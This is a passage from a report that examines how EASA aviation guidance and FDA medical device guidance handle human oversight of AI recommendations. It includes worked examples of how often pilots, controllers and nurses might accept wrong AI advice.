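| EXP-11 | Make explanations clear and unambiguous | Users perceive them correctly and can use them in their task |
| EXP-12 | Give users what they need to judge a decision | Explanations might cover the AI's goal, reasoning, data sources and training assumptions |
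| EXP-13, EXP-14 | Adjust the amount of detail, and let users adjust it where the system allows | Short explanations in urgent situations, more detail for novices |
| EXP-15, EXP-16 | Choose when to explain, and give more detail on request | Explanations before, during or after an action, depending on urgency and effect |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that explanations are valid | Nothing specific |
| EXP-18 | Train users to respond to warnings about unusual data or low confidence | Nothing specific |
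| EXP-19 | Tell users about unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act | Nothing specific |

EXP-12 is the most useful of these for catching bad advice, because it concerns what the user can do with an explanation. An applicant could test it by showing pilots a mix of right and wrong recommendations, each with its explanation, and recording how well the pilots tell them apart. EASA suggests what the explanation might contain but does not ask for this test. Even if an explanation contained everything on EASA's list, pilots might still be unable to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. In the clinician study that Stein summarises, explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from a biased model.

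In its guidance on how detailed explanations should be, EASA observes that users who trust a system may accept shorter explanations, while less trusting users may ask for more. This is a weakness in the guidance, because a designer who followed these preferences would give the least information to the users most likely to accept the system's mistakes.

Deciding when an AI system should explain its actions is also difficult. If the system can lower the landing gear, EASA wants it to tell the crew beforehand, because lowering the gear affects how the aeroplane flies. In an urgent situation, however, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation and accepts one afterwards. Until then, the crew have to judge the AI from their own training, their instruments and the behaviour of the aeroplane.

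### A partner with its own picture of the flight

EASA adds objectives for teaming, prefixed HF and written mainly for Level 2B. Under HF-01, the AI should build a "situation representation", a model of the aircraft or airspace, its surroundings and the state of the user. The applicant should ensure that the AI has the data it needs for every way of dividing the tasks, and enough computing power to process the data in time. Under HF-02, the AI should reinforce the user's awareness of the situation, for example through conversation or graphics suited to the phase of flight and the current task. Under HF-03, the AI should support a shared understanding of the situation with the user.

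A shared understanding helps only if it is correct. EASA considers it reasonable for users to consult the AI to reinforce their own awareness, since it can monitor more data than they can. But a pilot whose understanding of the flight comes from the AI's display will have difficulty noticing when that understanding is wrong. When an applicant duplicates a function to make it more reliable, EASA suggests checking that the errors of the two items are uncorrelated. The same check would be useful for a pilot and an AI that are supposed to catch each other's mistakes.

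#### Dividing the work

EASA distinguishes between the tasks that the human or the AI could perform (the allocation scheme) and who performs each task at a given moment (the allocation pattern). The scheme is fixed at both Level 2A and Level 2B. At 2A the designer also sets the pattern in advance, while at 2B the pattern can change during the flight. In EASA's example of a descent, the AI manages speed with the throttle and airbrakes while the pilot manages attitude and trim. The same task may not be assigned to both the pilot and the AI at once.

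This prevents the pilot and the AI from working against each other, but because the pattern changes, the pilot could think the AI still has a task it has handed back. A simulator trial would need to include such handovers, especially when the pilot is busy.

A Level 2B system should also be able to diagnose abnormal situations, assess the user's proposed solution and argue for another. A virtual co-pilot might do this in ordinary speech. Suppose pilots make 20 wrong decisions in 1,000, and the AI talks them out of 12. If it also talks them out of 3 correct decisions, the total falls to 11 errors. If it talks them out of 12 correct decisions, the total stays at 20. An applicant would therefore need to count both the wrong decisions the AI prevents and the correct decisions it overturns.

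#### Human error and AI failure

Later objectives cover speech and gesture, workload, human error and AI failure. For human error on the flight deck, EASA considers existing rule 25.1302 and its guidance to be a valid initial framework for Level 1 and a basis for further requirements at Level 2.

Air traffic control has no comparable rule. EASA acknowledges that Regulation 2017/373 does not require providers to consider human factors when they design equipment or introduce new technology. A safety assessment must cover the people affected by a change, but not necessarily from a human factors perspective. EASA therefore refers providers to existing material such as SESAR's human performance assessment.

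The applicant should list the ways the AI can fail and how to detect each one. It should also monitor whether incoming data falls outside the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions the developer designed the model for. If the data falls outside the wider domain of the whole system, the system should alert the user, who then needs a procedure to follow. But these alerts will not help when the AI is wrong about a situation that looks normal.

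### The HAIKU requirements

Researchers in HAIKU, an EU-funded project on AI in aviation, developed a more detailed set of requirements. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) lists 165 in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness. It uses EASA's levels but goes beyond EASA's scope to cover staff competence, well-being and organisational practices, which can indirectly affect whether people detect AI errors.

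They applied the requirements to three prototypes. One helps a pilot flying alone recover from a sudden shock by directing their attention to the right instruments, another helps a crew choose an alternative airport, and the third takes over repetitive tasks in a remote control tower. The tower assistant can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them, so a distracted controller could let a mistake through.

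The first prototype is the hardest case for human oversight because startle usually disrupts a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds, leaving the pilot least able to question the AI when it gives its first directions. Tests that use only correct directions would miss this problem, so some simulated emergencies should include directions to the wrong instrument.

The researchers judged the requirements by whether they gave the design teams new insights and convinced them to improve their designs. They concluded that the requirements could work for designs at different stages of maturity and levels of autonomy, and that the teams found the approach acceptable. These findings support using the requirements as a checklist during design, but they are not evidence that pilots or controllers catch more AI errors when a developer follows them.

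### Measuring the model but not the user

EASA's general standard in Issue 02 is that the risk should be no higher than with an equivalent conventional system. It sets no single error rate for AI. The applicant chooses measures of the AI's performance and, if the safety assessment is quantitative, uses them to estimate conservatively how likely each type of failure is.

That estimate needs a margin for error on new data. Suppose a model is wrong in 2% of the cases used to develop it, and the developer shows that its error rate on new cases should be at most 1 percentage point higher. The developer would then use 3% in the safety assessment.

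EASA warns that such figures are averages. A 3% error rate could mean that the model is wrong in 1% of easy cases, which make up 90% of the total, and in 21% of hard ones. EASA suggests that applicants look for conditions with unusually high error rates and restrict the system's use or add other protection in those conditions.

EASA also wants evidence that the developer has tested the model across its whole design domain, for example by dividing the range of conditions into cells and checking the data in each. Ten conditions with ten ranges each would produce 10 billion cells. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) addresses the difficulty of covering so many. EASA acknowledges that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging".

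Under Objective SA-03, the applicant should also define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to check that its design assumptions remain true once the system is in service.

For the user's errors, EASA refers to the existing flight deck guidance. In EASA's summary of that guidance, it is "impossible to predict the probabilities of error". The safety and human factors objectives described here contain no target for the user's errors or for the combined errors of the user and the AI.

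#### Why EASA treats them differently

EASA does not ask for a failure probability for conventional software either, but it asks for more when software uses machine learning, because the results are statistical and harder to predict.

An AI model is also much easier to measure than a person. A developer can run it on 100,000 stored cases, while a person could get tired or suspicious. Issue 02 covers only models that are frozen at approval, so the result remains valid until the developer changes the model or the conditions of use change. Users keep learning after approval, and after months of good advice they may conclude that they don't need to check it.

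These are good reasons to expect less precision about people, but the missing figure is still just as important. If the AI is wrong in 3% of cases and users accept between 10% and 60% of its errors, then between 0.3% and 1.8% of all cases end in a wrong action. A rough simulator study of the users could reduce this uncertainty more than measuring the AI's error rate to another decimal place.

EASA limits the possible harm by restricting where developers can use machine learning. It will not initially accept models trained on labelled examples in airborne equipment at the two highest assurance levels, which normally apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The limit is stricter for models trained on unlabelled data.

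This is probably the strongest protection in the guidance, because it does not depend on users noticing every mistake. But the severity assigned to a failure can depend on how the manufacturer assumes the crew will respond, as in the certification of the 737 MAX. If a manufacturer grades a failure as only major because it expects pilots to catch it, the function could qualify for machine learning even though nobody has measured whether pilots do catch it.

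In its 2026 paper, EASA suggests that AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work may not need formal qualification if someone or something fully and independently verifies their output. If a person does the verifying, the case for leaving a tool unqualified depends on how many of its errors that person finds. EASA also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and advises authorities to ask whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

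The data for an estimate may eventually exist. Under Objective EXP-09 in Issue 02, the applicant should provide a way to record how the AI behaves and how users interact with it, in enough detail to reveal deviations and long-term trends. An airline could use these records to count how often crews followed wrong advice, although an expert would have to identify which advice was wrong.

### From the AI Act to aviation rules

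The EU AI Act affects aviation mainly through other legislation. Its Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the law on which EU aviation safety rules are based, so that the European Commission must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk AI (Chapter III, Section 2) when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components. These requirements include human oversight (Article 14). Because the Commission only has to take them into account, it can adapt them to aviation, and an AI system that advises pilots need not meet exactly the same requirements as a hiring algorithm.

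EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four parts. EASA first writes a general framework, then guidance on complying with it. It next adapts the rules for the fields named in Article 108, and finally those for other fields, such as aerodromes. It intends to amend regulations including those on airworthiness, flight operations, crew licensing and air traffic management.

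#### The first proposal

EASA published the general framework as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). It consists of proposed detailed specifications, means of compliance and guidance. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reports that it covers Levels 1 and 2 and addresses AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

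In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA explains that the proposal classifies AI by its authority and adjusts the assurance requirements to its effect on safety. Several features match Issue 02. The proposal initially limits how critical an AI system can be and does not permit learning during operation. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records.

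EASA describes these indicators as part of checking and monitoring the AI system. It mentions no target for user error in this description or in its summary of the proposal. An organisation could still choose such a target as an indicator, for example a target for the share of planted mistakes that controllers reject in training.

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, and comments eventually closed in March 2026. In September, EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA had also not published a second proposal, planned for 2026, that will connect the general framework to the rules for each field. Until it does, a provider cannot know exactly how the new requirements will fit into a safety assessment under Regulation 2017/373.

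#### Users who are remote or absent

The draft Issue 03 extends the guidance to Level 3. EASA (2026) describes operations in which the user may be "either remotely present, or not present". The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. EASA accepted comments until 12 August 2026 through the comment-response document that accompanies the draft.

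At Level 3A, the user no longer watches every action and depends on alerts. If alerts detected 95% of dangerous failures and a remote supervisor responded correctly to 90% of those alerts, about 14.5% of the failures would continue unchecked. If several drones needed help at once and the supervisor responded correctly to only 60% of alerts, 43% would continue unchecked. Testing a supervisor with one drone at a time would not reveal this increase.

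At Level 3B there is no user during the operation, so a developer cannot rely on human intervention to reduce the risk. The evidence has to come from the system and from the people who design, maintain and monitor it.

### Objections from pilots

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, wants people to remain "the sole decision-making authority". In its comments to Halldale, it warns against any framework that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. This position conflicts with EASA's Level 2B, where the AI makes some decisions itself.

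Under the ECA's position, a harmful AI action could not go ahead just because the pilot had not noticed it. But pilots could still accept bad advice, as they already can at Level 1B, where they have full authority. Cockpit developers are using similar language. AVweb quotes Kairós Aeroespacial, whose software helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty, as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". That makes the pilot responsible for the decision, but the company would still need to test how pilots respond when the software compares the options wrongly.

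Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, suggested to Halldale that training organisations should focus on Level 1 in the short term. That would be a good opportunity to collect data on how trainees handle wrong advice, before higher-level systems can act on their own decisions.

The ECA also warns that an AI system outside its design domain may produce a made-up answer without alerting the user. EASA's monitoring objectives address this, provided that the monitor detects the unfamiliar conditions. If it does not, the crew receives a confident-sounding recommendation with no alert and has to find the mistake from other evidence.

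## Why medical device standards rank use errors by severity

Medical device manufacturers commonly manage risk under ISO 14971, an international standard that defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. For user mistakes, however, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks them to concentrate on severity. If a nurse could kill a patient by misreading the dose that an infusion pump recommends, the manufacturer should make the dose harder to misread, even if it expects misreadings to be very rare.

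### From risk to severity

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and how severe it could be. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) cites this definition in Section 2, but adds that probability is "very difficult to determine for use errors" and that nobody can anticipate many of these errors until they watch people use the device in simulation. It concludes that severity is "more meaningful" for deciding whether a manufacturer needs to eliminate or reduce the harm.

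The probability in the standard's definition is the probability of harm, which differs from the human error probability (HEP) because most errors do no harm. If nurses misread 1 dose in 10,000 and 1 misreading in 50 causes serious harm, the HEP is 1 in 10,000 but the probability of serious harm is 1 in 500,000. The FDA's doubts are about the HEP.

The 2016 text defines a use error as something a user does or fails to do that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result the user did not expect. The error must have caused harm or been capable of causing it, and the result must not be due to device failure alone. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm, which includes compromised medical care. The manufacturer sorts tasks by severity and tests all the critical ones with users. It should also consider rarely performed tasks carefully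 and decide whether to test them based on how severe the harm could be.

IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices, has a similar concept called "hazard relevant use scenarios". The Johner Institute, a consultancy, considers these largely equivalent to the FDA's critical tasks, so a manufacturer can use much of the same analysis for both.

The FDA's guidance is not binding, but US quality regulations require many manufacturers to include usability among their design requirements, because the regulations incorporate another standard, ISO 13485. The FDA revised its guidance in August 2026. According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, the agency listed changes to the definitions and the section on documentation, and the removal of a report outline. The list does not include the reasoning about probability, and Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates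 Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) describes the core expectations as unchanged.

Probability still has some role in the analysis of use errors. In *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, Fiala and Maiorana (2026), who work on the FDA's human factors team, present the table that the FDA recommends for this analysis. It has columns for the task, the possible error, the harm and its severity, but none for probability. However, they describe the purpose of the analysis as estimating "use-related risk". The FDA's 2022 draft of the guidance, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions*, defined that risk as a combination that includes probability.

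### Why the estimates are hard to trust

The FDA gives its reasoning on probability in one sentence, but other parts of the guidance help to explain it. Users differ in eyesight, literacy, experience and training, and they work in places that may be dark, noisy or full of similar devices. Suppose 90% of users misread a display once in 1,000 readings, and the other 10%, who have eyesight damaged by diabetes, misread it once in 20. The average error rate is about 0.6%, which is roughly six times the first group's rate and less than an eighth of the second's.

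The average misreading rate would still give the right total number of misreadings if the manufacturer knew the mix of users, but it may not know this before the device goes on sale. Variation between users is therefore a better reason to estimate the rate separately for each group than to make no estimate. The FDA already asks manufacturers to test distinct groups of users separately.

Small tests also miss rare errors. With 15 participants from each user group, the minimum the FDA recommends, a test has only a 14% chance of revealing an error that users in a group make 1% of the time. The agency therefore uses these tests to find errors and their causes, not to "quantify the frequency of any particular use error".

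Error rates from an old device also may not apply to a new one. In one of the FDA's examples, an electronic dial turns in the opposite direction from the mechanical dials it replaces. Years of data on the mechanical dial would be of little use in estimating how often people turn the new one the wrong way, and might make the manufacturer overconfident. The FDA wants manufacturers to search complaints, recalls and journal articles, but mainly to learn which errors occur. It is also wary of error rates from early trials of a prototype, because the participants may be unusually careful or well trained.

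Another argument for ranking by severity is that a manufacturer could use a claimed error probability of one in a million as an excuse to leave a confusing display unchanged. The FDA does not make this argument explicitly, but its rules on remaining risk do not allow that excuse. If serious errors persist in the final test, the manufacturer must show that reducing them further is impossible or impractical and that the device's benefits outweigh the risk. Promising to fix the design in the next version is not enough. The British nuclear regulator's reasoning is similar, since a plant that meets its numerical targets must still make reasonably practicable improvements.

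The FDA's point about unforeseen errors is weaker support for using severity, because an error nobody has foreseen has no severity rating either. But a manufacturer can rate the harm a task could cause without listing every way the task could go wrong. A nurse might give ten times the correct dose after missing a decimal point or reading the wrong line, and the worst result would be the same.

### What severity cannot decide

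Probability still matters when the manufacturer has to justify the risk that remains. In an example from the FDA, several people testing a blood glucose meter skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger, although they have read the warning. The agency considers the remaining risk acceptable because a further redesign would probably not help and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk of infection. That judgement depends on how likely an infection is, even though nobody has written down a figure for it.

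The chance that an error causes harm is often easier to estimate than the chance of the error itself. For example, doctors may have data on how often a tenfold overdose of a particular drug kills a patient. A manufacturer that does not trust its HEP could assume that the error happens every time and estimate only the chance that it causes harm. This would separate errors that are nearly always fatal from those that staff usually notice in time, without assuming that users rarely make them.

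Severity is also too coarse to rank many serious hazards. The FDA illustrates its method with a table of 12 hypothetical tasks that users fail. The potential harm is "serious injury or death" for ten of them and "serious injury" for the other two. The FDA presumably chose these examples because they were serious, so the tasks on a real device would vary more in severity, but a complicated device could still have dozens of critical tasks in the top category.

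This does not matter much if the manufacturer can fix all the errors. Severity then works as a threshold, and the manufacturer makes every practical improvement to the tasks above it. It matters more when one improvement can make another less effective. In another of the FDA's 12 examples, a user ignores a genuine overheating warning because the device has given repeated false alarms. If a manufacturer added an alert for every potentially fatal error, users might start ignoring all the alerts. To decide which alerts are worth the interruption, the manufacturer needs at least a rough idea of how often each error happens and how often each alert would be false.

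Data from devices already in use can help estimate an error rate, but complaints alone are usually not enough. A manufacturer that receives 20 reports of misread doses does not know how many other misreadings went unnoticed or unreported, or how many doses users read correctly. A pump that records every recommendation and every dose given could supply much of the missing information. The resulting rate would still be hard to apply to a pump with a new display, but easier to apply to one where only the reservoir size had changed.

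The FDA has moved some way towards using such evidence. Under the 2022 draft, a new device with any critical task needed a full human factors report with test results. The agency published the final version in May 2026 and began applying it in August. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*, reports that manufacturers can now also consider the interface's history of use, its complexity and whether existing safeguards are adequate. In an example that Fiala and Maiorana describe, a new blood lancet has critical tasks, but its manufacturer does not need to submit test results because the design is simple and similar products have been on the market for years. A record of safe use is evidence that serious errors are uncommon, so the decision not to require test results takes account of probability as well as severity.

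Nuclear analysts do estimate error probabilities, which suggests that doing so is difficult but not impossible. They need a number more than device manufacturers do, because they must combine operators, pumps and valves in a single model of the plant. Even so, their estimates can be very uncertain, as the hundredfold range in the earlier reactor example showed. A device manufacturer has little reason to estimate probabilities when deciding whether to enlarge the digits on a screen, but much more reason when choosing between two changes that help with different errors.

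### An infusion pump that recommends a dose

Suppose an infusion pump calculates a recommended rate for a drug, and a nurse reads the rate from the screen and types it in. The screen shows 1.5 millilitres an hour, but the nurse misses the decimal point and enters 15. Hospitals use the pump for a million recommendations a year. Staff usually notice the overdose in time, so only 1 misreading in 50 causes serious harm. The manufacturer will accept at most 10 cases of serious harm a year from this error.

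It is considering two changes. Larger digits and better contrast would halve misreadings. A dose limit, which blocks rates that are too high for the drug, would prevent 90% of the overdoses. All these figures are invented.

| Design | Serious harm per year if nurses misread 1 in 10,000 | Serious harm per year if nurses misread 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 20 |
| Clearer display | 1 | 10 |
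| Dose limit | 0.2 | 2 |
| Both | 0.1 | 1 |

An analyst who uses both probability and severity has to choose a human error probability (HEP). If the HEP is 1 in 10,000, the pump already meets the manufacturer's limit and needs no change. If it is 1 in 1,000, the clearer display is just enough to meet the limit. The manufacturer would need about 30,000 error-free trials to support the 1 in 10,000 figure, so in practice the decision could rest on an expert's guess.

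An analyst who uses severity alone does not need to choose between the two changes. A misread dose could kill a patient, so reading the dose is a critical task, and the manufacturer should make both changes if they are practical. It would still have to test the new design with users. Under FDA guidance, which takes its order of preference from ISO 14971, the manufacturer should change the design first, then add protective measures such as the dose limit, and rely on warnings and training last. A sentence in the manual about decimal points would not be enough if the manufacturer could make the decimal point easier to see.

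I expect most patients would prefer the second approach, since both changes are cheap and the first could leave the display unchanged.

Ranking use errors by severity alone gives no way to tell whether a change that costs more or creates a new hazard is worth making.

In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer modifies an implantable infusion pump. If it enlarges the reservoir without affecting how doctors program the pump, Fiala and Maiorana expect an explanation but no new test results. If it replaces the monochrome programming screen with a colour touchscreen, they expect a full test, partly because such devices have a history of use errors.

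### When the recommendation itself may be wrong

Now suppose an AI model calculates the rate for each patient and sometimes gets it wrong. A nurse might read a wrong rate correctly and enter it. Whether this is a use error depends on what the manufacturer expected the nurse to do. If the manufacturer relied on the nurse to check the rate, both the software and the nurse's failure to check contributed to the harm. If the manufacturer never mentioned checking, it could treat the overdose purely as a software failure, and nobody would test whether nurses catch wrong rates.

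AI recommendations strengthen some of the reasons for avoiding probabilities. Nurses may reject an absurd rate but accept one that is plausible but wrong, so the task "checks the recommendation" has no single human error probability (HEP). The HEP may also change when the manufacturer updates the model. But severity is also harder to use, because one wrong recommendation may be harmless and the next fatal. Rating the task by its worst result makes it critical, which is a good reason to test it, but the rating does not identify which wrong recommendations to include in the test.

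Estimating probabilities becomes easier in other respects. The manufacturer can count the model's dangerous recommendations on stored cases. Errors in checking may also be common enough to show up in a test with 15 nurses, unlike a misreading that happens one time in 10,000.

The manufacturer may need these figures to choose a design. Suppose it considers having the pump fill in the recommended rate automatically, so that the nurse only has to confirm it. The FDA lists automating error-prone tasks among the preferred kinds of solution, and in this example the change cuts misreadings from 100 to 5 per million recommendations. But nurses who no longer type the rate also check it less, and accept 60% of dangerous recommendations instead of 30%.

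| Dangerous recommendations per million | Wrong doses if the nurse types the rate | Wrong doses if the pump fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 130 | 65 |
| 500 | 250 | 305 |

Automatic entry halves the number of wrong doses with the more accurate model but makes the pump more dangerous with the less accurate one. Ranking errors by severity does not show this difference, because the worst result is a fatal overdose in every case. AI output that varies from case to case therefore weakens the argument for leaving probability out when ranking errors in checking the AI, but not when ranking simple misreadings.

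An update to the model raises the same problem. In another FDA example, a manufacturer changes the algorithm of software that detects lesions in the digestive tract but keeps the same interface, users and training. Fiala and Maiorana expect the submission to include only a conclusion and a short summary of the human factors evaluation, although the manufacturer must still manage risk. A missed lesion is as severe as it was before the update, but the software may now miss lesions more or less often, and doctors may look more or less carefully for lesions it has not marked.

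## How the FDA tests people who use AI-enabled devices

The FDA reviews tests that manufacturers run, and two kinds matter most for people who use AI. In a human factors validation test, the manufacturer watches people use the finished device and looks for dangerous mistakes, but deliberately does not calculate an error rate. In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same medical images with and without the AI, and the manufacturer compares their accuracy. This produces several error rates, but they average over cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

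### Watching people use the finished device

The FDA described the validation test in its 2016 human factors guidance and kept it in the 2026 revision. Participants should represent the people who will use the device and should perform every critical task with the final interface, in conditions realistic enough for the results to apply to actual use. Most tests are simulations, for example with a manikin as the patient. If nurses will use a pump in a dim ward while several alarms sound, the manufacturer should reproduce the lighting and the alarms.

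Participants should get roughly the training that real users will get, then a break before the test so that they can forget some of it. An hour is enough for some devices, while others need a day or more. Participants should live in the United States, because clinical practice and units of measurement differ elsewhere, and should not normally work for the manufacturer.

The person running the test should not help participants or tell them to read the instructions. Participants should not think aloud either, because people don't normally do so when they use a device. This rule is particularly useful when a device gives AI advice, because a nurse who has to explain why she is accepting a recommended dose may check it more carefully than she would on the ward.

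The manufacturer defines success for each task before the test. Observers then record errors and "close calls", in which a participant makes a mistake but recovers in time to prevent harm. They should time a task only if speed matters clinically, as it does with a defibrillator. The manufacturer uses open questions to test what is hard to observe, such as whether a clinician knows never to use a device in an oxygen-rich room. In interviews at the end, participants can explain what the observers saw, although some make several errors without noticing any of them.

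Questions could establish whether a doctor using an AI adviser knows that the developer did not train the model on children, but not whether the doctor will remember this when the model gives a confident answer about a child. Both are worth testing, because some pilots in Stein's paper said one thing and did another in the simulator.

#### Finding the cause of each error

The FDA wants the manufacturer to find the cause of every error and problem, and does not set a pass rate. In one of its examples, three participants start to purge an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. They say afterwards that the purge options on the screen confused them, and two participants who made no error say the same. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and nobody makes the error. With 15 participants, the original screen would have met a pass mark of 80%.

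If the final test reveals serious errors, the manufacturer needs data showing that any proposed fix, such as better training or a new warning in the manual, works. It may attribute some errors to the test itself, as when participants don't check an expiry date because they don't expect to be given an expired component. But if it needs many such explanations, the test was probably too unrealistic, and the manufacturer may have to run another.

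This method is harder to apply to bad AI advice. Suppose 3 of 15 doctors accept a wrong diagnosis from the AI. If they overlooked a notice that a blood result was missing, the manufacturer can make the notice more prominent. If they say the diagnosis looked right, no part of the screen is obviously at fault. The manufacturer could display the evidence against the diagnosis, or have doctors record their own diagnosis first, but it would have to test again to see whether either change helps.

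Participants may also never see bad advice unless the list of critical tasks includes rejecting it. If the list contains only "read the recommended dose" and "enter the dose", 15 nurses could complete both tasks correctly without seeing a wrong recommendation.

### Why 15 participants

The FDA's minimum of 15 people per user group comes from an experiment that Faulkner published in 2003, in which 60 people with varying computer experience used the same software. Faulkner drew 100 samples of each smaller group size from the 60 and calculated what share of the software's known problems those groups would have found.

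| Participants | Problems found by the worst sample | Problems found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 15 | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% |
| 30 | 97% | 99% |

Testing 30 participants instead of 15 finds only about 2% more of the problems on average, so the FDA treats 15 as a practical minimum. It does not claim that 15 is statistically correct for any particular device. The usual formulas assume that everyone has the same, known chance of running into each problem, but the FDA points out that people's chances vary considerably.

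Faulkner's figures contradict the assumption that every participant has the same chance of meeting every problem. If that were true, and five people found 86% of the problems, then 15 people should find about 99.7%. They found 97%, so they missed about ten times as many problems as the formula predicts. Some problems were evidently much rarer than others, and a small test misses the rarer ones.

The 97% also covers only the known problems in one piece of software, and it gives them all equal weight. It doesn't measure safety, because the 3% that a test misses could include a problem that kills a patient.

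A test with 15 participants will almost certainly reveal an error that users make 30% of the time. It has a 79% chance of revealing an error that they make 10% of the time, and a 54% chance of revealing one that they make 5% of the time.

A test of this size is much worse at measuring how often users make an error. If 5 of 15 participants accept a wrong recommendation, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 62%. Either rate would justify changing the design.

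### What the manufacturer sends to the FDA

A manufacturer may run a test without submitting the results. Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions* that it was not always clear which devices needed human factors testing as part of a submission, especially a 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA (2026) announced final guidance on the subject in the Federal Register on 29 May 2026, and the guidance has applied since 1 August.

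Fiala and Maiorana describe a series of questions for sorting submissions into three categories. The manufacturer first decides whether it is modifying a device that the FDA has already authorised. A new device can also count as a modification if its interface is similar to that of one of the manufacturer's own products and the manufacturer wants to reuse the earlier human factors work. For a modification, the manufacturer then checks whether the interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling will change. If any of these will, or if the device is completely new, the manufacturer looks for critical tasks that are new or affected by the change.

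If it finds any, it has to judge from the interface and the existing safeguards whether the FDA needs to see a new validation test.

| Category | When it applies | What the manufacturer submits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A modification changes nothing on the list above | A conclusion and a short summary |
| 2 | The submission involves no new or affected critical tasks, or it does but a new test is unnecessary | Also a description of the users and interface, a list of known use problems, and the reasons for not submitting a test |
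| 3 | The submission involves new or affected critical tasks and needs a new test | A full report, including the analysis of use-related risks and the test results |

Fiala and Maiorana say the last judgement leaves the most discretion. They expect a test will probably be necessary if users program the device, monitor it or change its settings through a complex interface. The same applies if devices of that type have a history of use errors, or if the risk has increased. A company that modifies a device may explain why its existing safeguards still work instead of submitting a new test, but Al-Faruque reports that the FDA wants objective evidence for the explanation.

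The category affects the paperwork but not the standard of testing. Fiala confirmed in July 2026 that a Category 1 device must meet the same validation standard as a similar Category 3 device. The manufacturer keeps the records, but FDA reviewers may see only a summary.

An update to AI software can fall into Category 1 even if it changes how often the software is wrong, as in the earlier example of lesion-detection software. The category might be different if the instructions stated the model's accuracy, because an update that changed that figure would also change the labelling. The manufacturer would then have to consider whether the change affected a critical task. It arguably would if doctors used the figure to decide how carefully to check the software's results.

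### The 2025 draft guidance on AI

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) deals with this kind of device directly. The agency issued it for comment on 7 January 2025 as a draft marked "Not for Implementation". A final version could differ, and it would still not be binding.

The FDA proposes that manufacturers show both that the device performs well and that people can use it properly. To show that people can use it, manufacturers would run the human factors validation test if the device has critical tasks, and could otherwise evaluate usability in another way. Usability here includes whether users "consistently and correctly receive, understand, interpret, and apply information" about the device.

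The FDA gives a good reason for this emphasis. A user can follow a simple decision tree, but may have no easy way to check the recommendation of a complex neural network. The agency expects the difficulty to increase in four situations:

- users have little training in interpreting the output of models;
- they have to act urgently;
- the model has no evident biological mechanism of action;
- the model changes through repeated updates.

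All four could apply to software that warns a busy emergency department about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

#### Finding, understanding and applying a warning

If a manufacturer relies on information to control a risk, and tests usability to show that this works, the test should show that users can find the information and apply it. The FDA does not prescribe a method, but the manufacturer should justify the one it chooses and set the protocol and analysis before testing.

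Suppose a model is less accurate for one subtype of a disease, and the manufacturer puts a warning about this on the results screen. The manufacturer could ask 15 doctors to find the warning and explain what it means for a particular patient. It could then give them a patient with that subtype and a wrong result from the model, and see whether they order another test. If 14 doctors find the warning, 12 explain it correctly and 7 order another test, the warning is easy to find but often doesn't lead doctors to check the result. If the manufacturer had checked only whether doctors could find the warning, it would have wrongly concluded that the warning worked.

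For more complex devices, the FDA suggests a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the AI's output and what they did next. Such a study could show how often users accept wrong advice. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, 500 recommendations would include about 10 wrong ones, and experts could examine what happened after each. The results might still be too favourable because, as the FDA warns in its human factors guidance, people in clinical studies generally have different training and closer supervision than ordinary users.

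Under the 2025 draft, manufacturers may need to address any risk from misunderstanding the device, not only the risk of serious harm, as in the human factors guidance. The draft also repeats a statement from a 1996 FDA rule that manufacturers should calculate risks "in both normal and fault conditions", including the risks from user error. This is hard to reconcile with the FDA's view that the probability of a use error is very difficult to determine. The section on risk assessment does not explain how to calculate the risk when a user accepts a wrong AI result.

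#### The human-AI team

The FDA also wants manufacturers to consider how well people and AI perform together, specifically whether the intended user does at least as well with the new device as without it, or as with a different device.

The focus of testing depends on what the device does. For a largely autonomous system, the manufacturer may focus on the model's accuracy alone. For a device that helps a clinician decide, it should focus on the clinician's performance with the device. In some cases the FDA may need both. A model that is right in 95% of cases could still add nothing if those are mainly the cases clinicians already get right on their own.

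### Reader studies

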